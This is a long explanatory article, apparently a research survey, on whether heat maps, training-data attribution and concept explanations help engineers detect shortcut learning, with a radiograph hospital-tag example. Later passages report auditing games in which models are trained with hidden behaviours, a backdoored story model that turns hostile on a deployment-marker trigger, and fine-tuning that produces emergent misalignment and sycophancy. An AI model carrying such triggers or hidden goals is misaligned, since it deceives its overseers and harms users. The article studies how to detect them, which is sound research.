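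Cardozo and colleagues also criticized those measures because heat maps of pure noise, which can't contain any information about a network, still scored 0.965 on K-SSD and 0.996 on CCM. Adebayo and colleagues had reported an SSIM below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The two groups presumably scaled their images differently. If so, an SSIM value means little without a baseline computed the same way.

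The tests covered Integrated Gradients, TracIn, and a concept method that predicts the values of named concepts from a network's activations. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The images came from two artificial datasets, dSprites (flat shapes such as hearts and ovals) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects).

| Images and shortcut | Heat maps | Training-point ranking | Concepts |
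|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| Solid objects, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| Solid objects, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| Solid objects, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Every score is above 0.5, so all three families contained some information about the shortcut. No family was best overall. Training-point ranking did best on the flat shapes, and heat maps did best on the solid objects, where they were nearly perfect.

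The most surprising scores are for images that had no shortcut and belonged to a class the shortcut never accompanied. For the engineer, such an image would be an untagged hand from an older child. For the flat shapes with the square, the classifier reached 0.860 with training-point rankings, but only 0.590 with heat maps and 0.578 with concepts. For the solid objects with the square, it was right every time with heat maps. CCM represents an engineer who sees only images without the shortcut. These results show that explanations of such images can differ systematically between the two kinds of network.

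### Why people can't see it

Cardozo and colleagues also created "ideal" explanations, which highlight or retrieve exactly what a person would want them to. For images from the unrelated class without the shortcut, ideal explanations are the same for both kinds of network, so the classifier could only guess (0.496 for training-point rankings with the stripe). With real rankings for the stripe, it reached 0.829 on these images, so it must have been using some pattern that isn't part of what these explanations are supposed to mean.

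A classifier can do this by adding up differences that are too small to see. Suppose each pixel of a heat map is slightly brighter, on average, when the network has a shortcut. If the difference is $\delta$ standard deviations and the $n$ pixels vary independently, the best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta=0.05$, one pixel gives an accuracy of 51%, which is barely better than guessing. Ten thousand pixels give 99.4%. Neighbouring pixels in a real heat map aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a person looking at the two maps would see no difference at all.

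Another difference is that the classifier was trained on thousands of explanations from 140 networks, each labelled "shortcut" or "no shortcut", while the engineer has one network and no labels.

More importantly, the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that the classifier wasn't given the square's location. The classifier was trained on networks that relied on the square, then tested on other networks that did too. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each shortcut. They didn't test whether a classifier trained on squares and stripes could recognise a network that relies on hospital tags, which it would have to do to help someone who has never thought of tags.

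The subtitle of Cardozo and colleagues' paper says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts, which seems too strong. Their results show that explanations of ordinary images can contain traces of a shortcut, but this doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues' finding about people. Cardozo and colleagues also say that people often can't perceive this information.

The artificial images probably made the task easier too. Each contains one simple object, and the images vary in only a few ways, so networks trained on them may differ little apart from the shortcut. Hand radiographs vary in exposure, position, anatomy and disease, and this variation could hide a faint trace. The ranking of the families changed even between two artificial datasets, so the engineer can't use it to choose a family for X-rays.

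The classifier might also have detected a side effect of training on altered data, such as generally fainter maps, instead of reliance on the shortcut. That would be fine for sorting networks, but it wouldn't help her identify the shortcut.

Concepts had the lowest score in five of the six rows, yet TCAV was the only method that led anyone in the user study to reject the spurious model. The two studies used different concept methods, but the contrast makes sense because a person can read all of a few numbers labelled with concept names, even though they contain less information than a heat map or a list of training images.

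### Other studies with people

Sixt and colleagues asked 240 people to find out what a network relied on. The images showed two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks and distinguished by leg position. The researchers made the animals' colour and block shape partly predictive of the kind, then changed one attribute at a time to confirm that the network used both. Participants rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant.

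One group saw automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by five images with the matching regions highlighted. A second group saw counterfactuals, in which an image changes gradually until the network's prediction changes. The third saw only 50 images sorted by the network's confidence in its prediction, with no explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings among the 192 participants whose answers passed the quality checks; guessing would give 50%.

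| What participants saw | All five attributes | Leg position | Colour | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People who saw concepts did worse than guessing, so the explanations misled them. Their written answers suggest this happened because many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image. One participant thought leg position couldn't matter because the system had highlighted the whole animal and not just the legs. Colour and shape also occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted region can't show which of them the network used. The concepts weren't very good either, since even the five that Sixt and colleagues selected correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34).

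Counterfactuals didn't do significantly better than the sorted images overall. They helped people find the colour bias, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered.

The engineer can sort her own images the same way with very little effort. If she arranges her radiographs by their pre-puberty score, the top of the page will be full of tags. She still has to notice them, which would be harder in practice than it was for the participants in Sixt and colleagues' study, who were given the five attributes to rate.

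Heat maps have done better in some experiments. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that their usefulness varied widely between scenarios. One scenario was about detecting bias in a network that tells wolves from huskies. The best heat map method helped people with the same task in the later test of CRAFT. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the 2021 experiments again and adds that people were worse at predicting the network's answers with uninformative explanations than with none.

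Even when a heat map clearly shows the shortcut, people may not act on it. In a study described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Their accuracy was about 73% without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them.

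The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but didn't help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. The clinicians were busy diagnosing patients, so this result may not apply to an engineer whose only job is to examine the network. It is more worrying for anyone who expects doctors to catch shortcuts that the developers missed. The US Food and Drug Administration seems to expect this, since it asks developers to let clinicians review a model's logic.

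### Searching without a suspicion

An engineer who looks at heat maps one at a time may not notice that the same corner is highlighted in many of them. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the heat maps of many images by similarity, and each group may correspond to a different strategy the network uses. For example, radiographs with a bright tag in the corner could form one group. The engineer would then have only a few groups to inspect, and could find the tag without already suspecting it.

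Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a shortcut. They deliberately made the task hard by using little data and very few images in which the shortcut and the class didn't go together. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. Both conditions are common in medicine, and very unequal groups are typical of a strong shortcut. Someone also has to recognise that a group reflects a shortcut and not, say, a real difference in anatomy.

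For language models, researchers have adapted the blinded study into an "auditing game". They train a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure how much a tool helps an auditor who doesn't know what it is. In *AuditBench* (2026), the auditor is an AI agent. The agent investigates the model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Some of its tools only send prompts to the model, while others, including sparse autoencoders, examine the activations.

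This tests discovery better than asking people whether they would recommend a model, because the auditor has to name the fault, but it doesn't remove the doubt about planted faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same design and warns that results can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The same doubt applies to the "MGH" tag, which Adebayo and colleagues pasted onto every pre-puberty hand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

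## How do the failures of the three families differ?

None of the three families reliably leads an engineer to a shortcut she hasn't thought of. Some of the reasons apply to all three, because the methods share much of their mathematics. Other reasons depend on what each kind of score leaves out, and these determine which mistake she is likely to make.

### The same techniques

Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution methods differ mainly in what they score and much less in how they compute the scores. Some methods use perturbation. Occlusion removes a patch of the image, leave-one-out retraining removes a training example, and both record the change. Gradient maps and influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect of a change without making it. LIME and datamodels use linear approximation, fitting a weighted sum to the results of many removals.

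Feature attribution and training-point ranking also share some smaller ideas. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an image, and TRAK averages over several trained networks. Integrated Gradients and TracIn both add up small changes, the first along a path from the baseline to the input and the second over the course of training.

Their third family is model components, such as neurons and layers, so the argument needs one more step to cover concepts. Fel and colleagues supply it. Suppose a layer's activations $a$ are a sum of concept directions $v_i$ in amounts $u_i$. The class score $h$ then becomes a function of the amounts:

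$$s(u)=h\Big(\sum_i u_iv_i\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial u_i}=\nabla h(a)\cdot v_i$$

TCAV uses the derivative on the right. It is therefore a gradient method with concepts in place of pixels, except that it keeps only the sign of each derivative and counts these signs over many images.

Other feature attribution methods also work on the amounts. At the layer just before the class scores, $h$ is usually linear, $h(a)=w\cdot a+b$, so concept $i$ contributes $u_i(w\cdot v_i)$. Gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all return exactly this number if the baseline is zero. Fel and colleagues prove that these methods are optimal at this layer on three measures of faithfulness. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept explanations, uses gradient times input for this reason and because it is simple. At earlier layers, the methods can disagree.

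Zhang and colleagues see the similarities between the families as a source of new methods, since a technique from one family may work in another. For the engineer, the similarities mostly mean that the same failures recur. Duplicates can cause both occlusion and leave-one-out retraining to miss a shortcut, and saturation can cause both a gradient map and a TCAV score to miss one. If two methods with the same weakness find nothing, she learns little more than she would from one of them.

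### The chosen counterfactual

Every score compares the actual situation with a counterfactual, and someone has to choose it. The simplest method in each family multiplies a rate of change by a distance:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-x_i')\qquad\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\epsilon}\Big(-\frac1n\Big)\qquad\qquad \nabla h\cdot(\mu_C-\mu_R)$$

The first expression is gradient times input with a baseline $x'$. The second is the influence function for reducing a training example's weight by $1/n$. The third is the derivative along a CAV that has not yet been scaled to length 1. This CAV is made from the average activations of the concept images, $\mu_C$, and of the comparison images, $\mu_R$. The comparison images have the same role as the baseline.

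The network determines the rate, but the user or the software's default settings determine much of the distance. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. A different set of comparison images can reverse the sign of a concept score, as it did for "stripes".

The $-1/n$ looks less arbitrary, but removing an example leaves other things to decide. The rest of the training run could use the same random choices or new ones, and a model that learns from its own outputs could keep its old data or collect more. Rege concludes that researchers should specify the target before judging how well a formula approximates it.

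*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to choose a baseline in medicine. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, a disease can appear as an absence of the normal muscle contractions, so the diseased regions have low values. If the baseline is all zeros, the difference between the recording and the baseline is close to zero in those regions.

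They set three conditions for a better baseline: the network should find no evidence of the disease in it, it should look like a plausible patient, and it should stay close to the original image. A generative model produces such a baseline by turning the patient's recording or scan into a healthy version. On three medical datasets, Integrated Gradients gave more faithful maps with these baselines than with zeros, blurred images, noise or random training images.

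This works because pixels that the generator leaves unchanged score exactly 0, which keeps healthy tissue dark on the map. The same property can hide a shortcut. If a generator makes the bones in the engineer's radiograph look older but leaves the letters "MGH" in place, the tag scores 0 however much the network relies on it. A generator trained on the spoiled data might also remove the tag, because older hands in that data never have one, and the map could then highlight the letters. The same network could therefore look sound or defective depending on what the generator changes.

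### What each score leaves out

A heat map shows where in the input the model found something but, as Schnoor and colleagues note, often doesn't show what it found. A training-point ranking identifies a whole radiograph and doesn't separate the effect of its tag from that of its bones. A concept score comes with a name, but the name may not fit the direction it labels, and the network may not use that direction.

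| | Feature attribution | Training-point ranking | Concept attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must supply | An output to explain and, often, a baseline | A test example and an output or loss | Concept images, comparison images and a layer; or names for discovered concepts |
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs; for many methods, gradients | Training data and usually parameters; sometimes a record of training | Activations and usually gradients of a middle layer |
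| Typical false alarm | A bright tag in a network that doesn't rely on it | A tagged image that ranks high because of its bones | A high score for a concept that only accompanies the one in use |
| Typical miss | A shortcut without a clear location, such as blur | A shortcut spread over so many images that each has almost no effect | A concept that nobody listed or recognised |
| How to check the claim | Edit the input | Retrain without the examples | Edit the activations |
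| Flaw of the check | The edited input may be unlike any real one | Retraining is noisy and produces a different network | The edit may work through a pathway that real inputs never use |

### Three imperfect checks

Editing the input is the easiest check, and it leaves the network unchanged. But the network may react to the edit itself, as when black patches elsewhere in a brain scan changed a correct prediction of "tumour" to "healthy". Sridhar and colleagues find that this bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing, so covering a small tag with ordinary film background is much safer than blacking out everything except the tag. Researchers also use such edits to compare heat maps, but *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds that common ways of removing pixels often fail to separate valid maps from random ones.

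Retraining tests the effect of removal directly, but two runs on the same data can give different outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual remedy, averaging over five or more runs. It also notes that using the same retrained network for every test example makes the errors correlated. If the engineer tries a thousand radiographs on a single retrained network, she doesn't get a thousand independent checks, because one unlucky run could affect them all.

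Averaging takes a lot of computation. For the small language model GPT-2, *LoRIF* (2026) checked the effect of removing 50 training examples, one at a time, with 50 random seeds. Each seed needed one training run on the full data and 50 with an example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. The same procedure for all 12,282 radiographs would take 614,150 runs.

Editing the activations avoids both retraining and strange images, but it can put a layer into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this with many editing methods. It is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In cases the paper calls pernicious, the edit activates a hidden pathway and may still produce the expected answer. The engineer might push the activations along the "tag" direction, see the pre-puberty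 score rise, and conclude that the network uses the tag, even though the rise came from units that are inactive for every real radiograph.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built cases where they could recognise this error. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways stayed silent on every test prompt. After each edit, they switched the pathways off to see whether the new answer depended on them.

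On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far an edit moved the activations from their natural values did worse than chance at identifying misleading edits for every model. A better test restricted the later units to the ranges they have on natural inputs and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This test was much less reliable when each unit in the hidden pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

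In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful edits of one demanding type on a grammar task. For these edits, an optimiser searched for a direction that changed the answer, but it couldn't use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures are reassuring, though the test can't detect every hidden pathway. A CAV made from averages is probably less prone to this problem than a direction chosen because it changes the output, but a large push along any direction could still move activations outside their natural range.

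### How people fill the gaps

A correct score helps only if the reader also understands it correctly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats correctness and understanding separately, and readers can misunderstand even a simple score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers sentences in which the strength of a colour marked each word's importance to a model, then asked them to rate how important one of the words had been from 1 to 7.

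Each word's colour already showed its importance score, yet word length and other irrelevant factors affected the 7,500 ratings. For example, people tended to underrate the importance of short words. Showing the scores as bar charts removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these distortions with SHAP scores on Wikipedia texts.

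Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, examine what readers add to an explanation. They start from psychological research on how people explain behaviour, and illustrate it with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h one. The car drove too fast, hit a bump and left the road. A full explanation has four parts:

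- *Causes of the representation*: the sign and the debris, which affected how the software represented the world.
- *The internal representation*: a speed limit of 50.
- *External causes*: the bump, which contributed to the crash without changing that representation.
- *A contrast case*: with a clean camera, the car would have driven at 20 and stayed on the road.

Each family's explanations omit a different important part. Readers tend to fill in that part themselves, often by imagining how they would have reasoned.

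Feature attribution points to a cause in the input but doesn't show how the model represents it. If it highlights the word "Mexican" in the positive review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", the reader can't tell whether the model treats the word as a nationality or a type of food. It also doesn't specify which alternative the word is being compared with, and replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" is a different test from replacing it with "fish".

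A training example also does not show which representation the model uses. Suppose a model classifies a cat as a carnivore and the most influential training image is a tiger. A reader may conclude that the model has learned to use stripes, or that it has learned something about the cat family. If the model wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore and the same tiger ranks first, the reader may take the tiger as a contrast and look for differences instead of similarities.

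Concept attribution shows which concept a model represents, but not what in the input caused that representation. If "whiskers" scores high for a picture of a cat, the reader will naturally look at the cat's whiskers, although the model may have responded to blades of grass. The reader also has to guess whether "striped" means striped as opposed to plain or as opposed to dotted.

Jacovi and colleagues examine only how a reader might understand the explanations, not whether the explanations are faithful. Their readers are hypothetical, and the analysis doesn't show how often each misreading occurs. But in the experiment with abstract animals, highlighted regions misled people about what the network used, which gives the analysis some support.

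### Three misreadings of one radiograph

Suppose each family gives the engineer a correctly computed explanation of her tagged radiograph of a pre-puberty hand. The heat map is bright on the letters "MGH". She concludes that the network has learned to recognise this hospital's initials, and that it will be safe in hospitals with other tags. But the network may respond to any bright lettering near the edge of the film. She can test this by pasting an "L", the usual marker for a left hand, onto an untagged radiograph of an older child. If the network's answer switches to pre-puberty, her conclusion was wrong.

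The top-ranked training point is another tagged hand with very similar bones. She knows that doctors judge maturity from the bones, so she assumes that the network matched the two hands by their bones. A radiograph from another hospital with equally similar bones but no tag would expose the mistake if the network put it in a different class. That image could also differ in other ways, such as exposure, so she should also cover the tag on her original radiograph and see whether its class changes.

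The concept "immature wrist" gets a high score, so she assumes that the network used the wrist. But she took her examples of immature wrists from the training data, where every pre-puberty hand has a tag, so the CAV points partly towards the tag. To check for this, she can paste a tag onto an image of a hand with a mature wrist and measure the activations along the CAV. If they move towards "immature wrist", something other than the wrist is affecting them.

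Her mistake about the bones could be discovered without anyone suspecting the tag, because ordinary radiographs from another hospital would contradict it. Jacovi and colleagues recommend this kind of continued testing. They call an explanation successful if a reasonable search finds no contradiction between what the person now expects and what the model does.

The definition makes sense for everyday use, but it depends heavily on where the person searches. If all the engineer's test images come from the original hospital, the tag and the bones always indicate the same answer. She could check thousands of images without finding a reason to doubt her belief about the bones, and by this definition the explanation would have succeeded. Ten images in which the tag and the age class don't go together would be more useful.

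### Should anyone rank the families?

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation is a statistic of a function, much as a mean or a median is a statistic of a dataset. Each statistic answers some questions and not others. They consider it absurd to test whether the mean or the median is better at interpreting a set of distributions. By the same reasoning, ranking the three families would be a mistake, because their scores refer to changes in different things, namely the input, the training run and the activations.

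This is a good argument against an overall ranking, but statisticians do compare the mean and the median when both are used for the same task, such as estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution. In large samples from a normal distribution, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the median's variance is half the mean's. It is likewise fair to compare the three families on finding out whether a network relies on a tag. The best family can also change with the data, as it did when Cardozo and colleagues tested all three on two sets of artificial images.

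Bordt and colleagues also advise against using an explanation to infer a property that another statistic already measures. For a suspected tag, that statistic is the spurious score, which the engineer can compute by pasting the tag onto radiographs from other classes. She needs the three families mainly to suggest what to test. Because a false alarm only adds one more test but a miss could put a defective network into use, she should care more about what a method tends to miss than about how often it raises a false alarm.

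## Can the three kinds of explanation be combined in one system?

A training-point ranking gives the engineer whole radiographs, without separating the tag from the bones. A concept score can isolate the tag, but it doesn't show which images the network learned about tags from or where in a radiograph the network found one. Some researchers fill such gaps for an existing network by using one kind of explanation to supplement another. Others train a new model designed to provide all three kinds.

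### Finding the training data behind a concept

An ordinary influence function estimates how a training example affects the loss on one test example. If the test example is a harmful answer from a language model, the loss depends on every word in the answer, so the top-ranked training texts may share its vocabulary without being harmful.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with the strength of a concept. They take a direction $v$ in a layer's activations, such as a CAV or a sparse autoencoder latent, and measure how far a test input's activations $a$ extend along it:

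$$f_v(x,\theta)=v\cdot a(x,\theta)$$

Giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight changes this quantity at the rate

$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Only the first gradient differs from the usual formula. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign. With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on $z$ strengthens the concept.

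Suppose a network has two parameters, both with a curvature of 1. Raising the first strengthens the network's response to the tag, and raising the second strengthens its response to immature bones. Both changes lower the loss on the engineer's tagged radiograph at the same rate. Training on image A raises only the first parameter, with strength 1, and training on image B raises only the second, with strength 2. An ordinary influence function ranks B above A, by 2 to 1. For the concept "tag", A scores 1 and B scores 0.

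Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained again on the rest. Another language model then rated the retrained models' answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil".

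For "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest scores could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the model's "evil" score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples. The retrained models did change, which is better evidence than a list of examples that look relevant. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, a method that takes less compute did best on two of the four datasets.

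The tests favoured the method somewhat. The concept vectors and the rating procedure came from the same earlier project, so the vectors probably matched the ratings well. An engineer who makes her own vector from a few dozen images would probably get weaker results.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training texts by sparse autoencoder features. For one violent answer, ordinary influence functions ranked features such as "legal terms" and "tax relief" highest, while Concept Influence ranked features about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. Ordinary influence scores measure a change in loss and Concept Influence scores measure a change in activation, so it means little that the top Concept Influence score was nearly 2,000 times the top ordinary influence score.

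### A faster approximation

Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function. For 1,000 training examples, Kowal and colleagues measured these times, leaving out the preparation of the inverse Hessian:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

They derive the two fast methods by simplifying the formula. Let $J_{\text{test}}$ and $J_z$ hold the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, for the test input and the training example. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

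$$-v^\top J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

Replacing $J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top$ with the identity as well leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_aL(z)$, which no longer depends on the test input. Training on an answer $y$ should move the activations away from those of the model's own answer $y'$ and towards those of $y$. The projection difference therefore uses

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

and the vector filter keeps only $v\cdot a(x,y)$. If a training answer measures 5 along "evil" and the model's own answer already measures 5, the vector filter gives 5 and the projection difference gives 0, because the model has nothing to learn from that answer.

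This is only loosely an approximation, since nothing in the mathematics makes either matrix close to the identity. The vector filter measures how strongly a text expresses the concept, and only experiments can show whether that predicts influence. The filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, presumably because wrong arithmetic doesn't look evil even when training on it makes a model more evil.

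The vector filter did best on a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Part of this reduction in the "evil" score may come from training on less data, because harmfulness rose with the amount of data.

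### What a wrong concept vector does to the ranking

Any error in the concept vector carries over to the ranking. If the engineer's "tag" vector points partly towards "dark", Concept Influence will rank dark radiographs too high. The list will still look reasonable if many of those radiographs also have tags.

The rest of the network may also not use a layer's tag information, even if the vector represents the tag correctly. The formula contains the activation but not the class score, so it would identify the images that led the layer to represent tags even if tags never affect the answer. She should therefore first test whether moving the activations along the vector changes the pre-puberty score. Xie and Al-Moubayed's test of SHAP on sparse autoencoder features had a similar gap, because it explained a classifier but was meant to describe a language model.

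Kowal and colleagues also tried to find a concept without choosing it in advance. They trained a small story-writing model, with 33 million parameters, to give hostile output whenever a prompt contained a deployment marker. They then used crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders, to find features that had changed during this training, and ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The best set of features separated hostile from normal examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 (chance is 0.5). The search didn't use the trigger, but it did use the model from before the hostile training and a separate set of clean data, neither of which the hospital's engineer has.

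### Concepts in generated images

Image generators raise a similar problem for copyright. Suppose one produces a pencil drawing of Pikachu. The character's owner wants to know which training images the model learned Pikachu from, but TRAK tends to retrieve pencil drawings of other things. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from TRAK's developers, changes the influence formula to target one concept in the picture.

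Their method is for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the network predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the current image $x_t$, given a prompt. Comparing its predictions for two prompts isolates the character:

$$d=\epsilon_\theta(x_t;\text{"pencil drawing of Pikachu"})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t;\text{"pencil drawing"})$$

The gradient of their concept loss is proportional to $-d^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$, so $d$ has the same role as $v$ in Concept Influence. Finding $d$ requires no example images, but $d$ can be impure in the same way as $v$. Removing the word "Pikachu" may also remove yellow colouring and cartoon outlines, and the ranking would then include images from which the model learned those features.

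The method can explain a concept in general or as it appears in one picture. To explain "dog" in general, it averages over many generated images. To explain "dog" in a picture of a bulldog-like animal, it follows the noise that produced that picture and retrieves images of bulldog-like dogs.

Park and colleagues also replace the gradient of the ordinary training loss, which is very noisy, with one that points towards generating the particular training image. Their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks. But the influence formula assumes that $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss that training minimised. With a different loss, the score no longer estimates what removing the image would do, so it has to be supported by tests. A picture search would also find images of Pikachu, so in a dispute over payment the owner would need evidence from removing images and retraining.

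### Putting concepts on the heat map

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine heat maps with concept scores for image classifiers:

1. A language-and-vision system proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds them in images.
2. For each attribute, they subtract the average activations of other attributes' segments from the average activations of its own. This gives a CAV.
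3. They reduce the CAV to one weight for each of the layer's feature maps, and add up the maps with those weights. The result shows where the network responds to the concept.
4. They multiply this map by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, so that only places where the concept and the relevance coincide stay bright.
5. They blank out the concept's region and measure the relative fall in the class probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives the concept a weight of 0.25.

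An earlier method, Visual-TCAV, also produced concept maps but needed people to collect the example images. ConEx's maps work only for convolutional networks, because transformers mix information between positions.

This could have helped the people who saw a map highlight the whole animal and concluded that leg position didn't matter. However, two concepts that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a beak, still get overlapping maps, and blanking out the region removes both. The blank region itself may also disturb the network.

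The automatic choice of concepts is a bigger problem for someone checking whether the network has learned a shortcut. ConEx keeps attributes that describe the class and together cover the object. A hospital tag in the corner of a film neither describes a young hand nor covers part of one. Elisha and colleagues suggest that meaningful concepts may reduce the influence of background artefacts on the explanation. But if the network relies on such an artefact, an explanation that leaves it out is less faithful, and the engineer would see labelled bones instead of the tag.

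### A model built to be explained

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that repairs like these address the wrong problem, because ordinary training does nothing to make a model support any of the three kinds of explanation. They trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to support all three. For any passage it writes, users can get scores for prompt tokens, scores for concepts, and a list of similar training texts.

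Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens replaced by a mask, so the mask's embedding is a natural baseline for an absent token. Steerling's input scores are Integrated Gradients from that baseline to the actual token's embedding. Madsen and colleagues also masked users' prompts during instruction tuning, so that prompts with missing tokens would remain within the training distribution.

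This is a better baseline than an embedding of zeros, but it has two problems. First, the model was trained on only the ends of the path between the two embeddings, not on the mixtures of mask and word between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as made of states from training. Second, they define input attribution as the change in output from masking one token, and an Integrated Gradients score needn't equal that change when tokens interact. Masking the token and running the model again would measure the change directly.

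The concept scores come from a layer just before the output. Steerling's transformer produces a list of activations $h$ at each position, and the concept layer splits it into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, which have names. The second, $\hat u$, is a weighted sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers itself. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. The output layer is linear, so with $W_y$ for the weights of token $y$, its logit splits the same way:

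$$\ell_y=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

If the three terms are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the logit is their sum, 3.0, and the first term splits exactly into a contribution from each named concept.

To get the names, a language model tagged 44 million short passages. Software grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the associated words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

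One loss trains the model to predict the labels, and others train it to keep information out of the residual. For part of training, the correct labels also randomly replace some of the model's concept predictions. Madsen and colleagues do this partly to prevent concept leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information that its name doesn't describe.

### Performance and interpretability scores

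Guide Labs reports that training used 1.35 trillion tokens and $7.6\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. The first and longest stage ran on 320 A100 chips for about 21 days.

The base Steerling model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Madsen and colleagues describe this as within about 10% of the other models. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%.

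These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in data and computation. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, and found only a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with scale. They didn't train a version of the 8-billion-parameter model without the layer.

They also measured interpretability after each stage:

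| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
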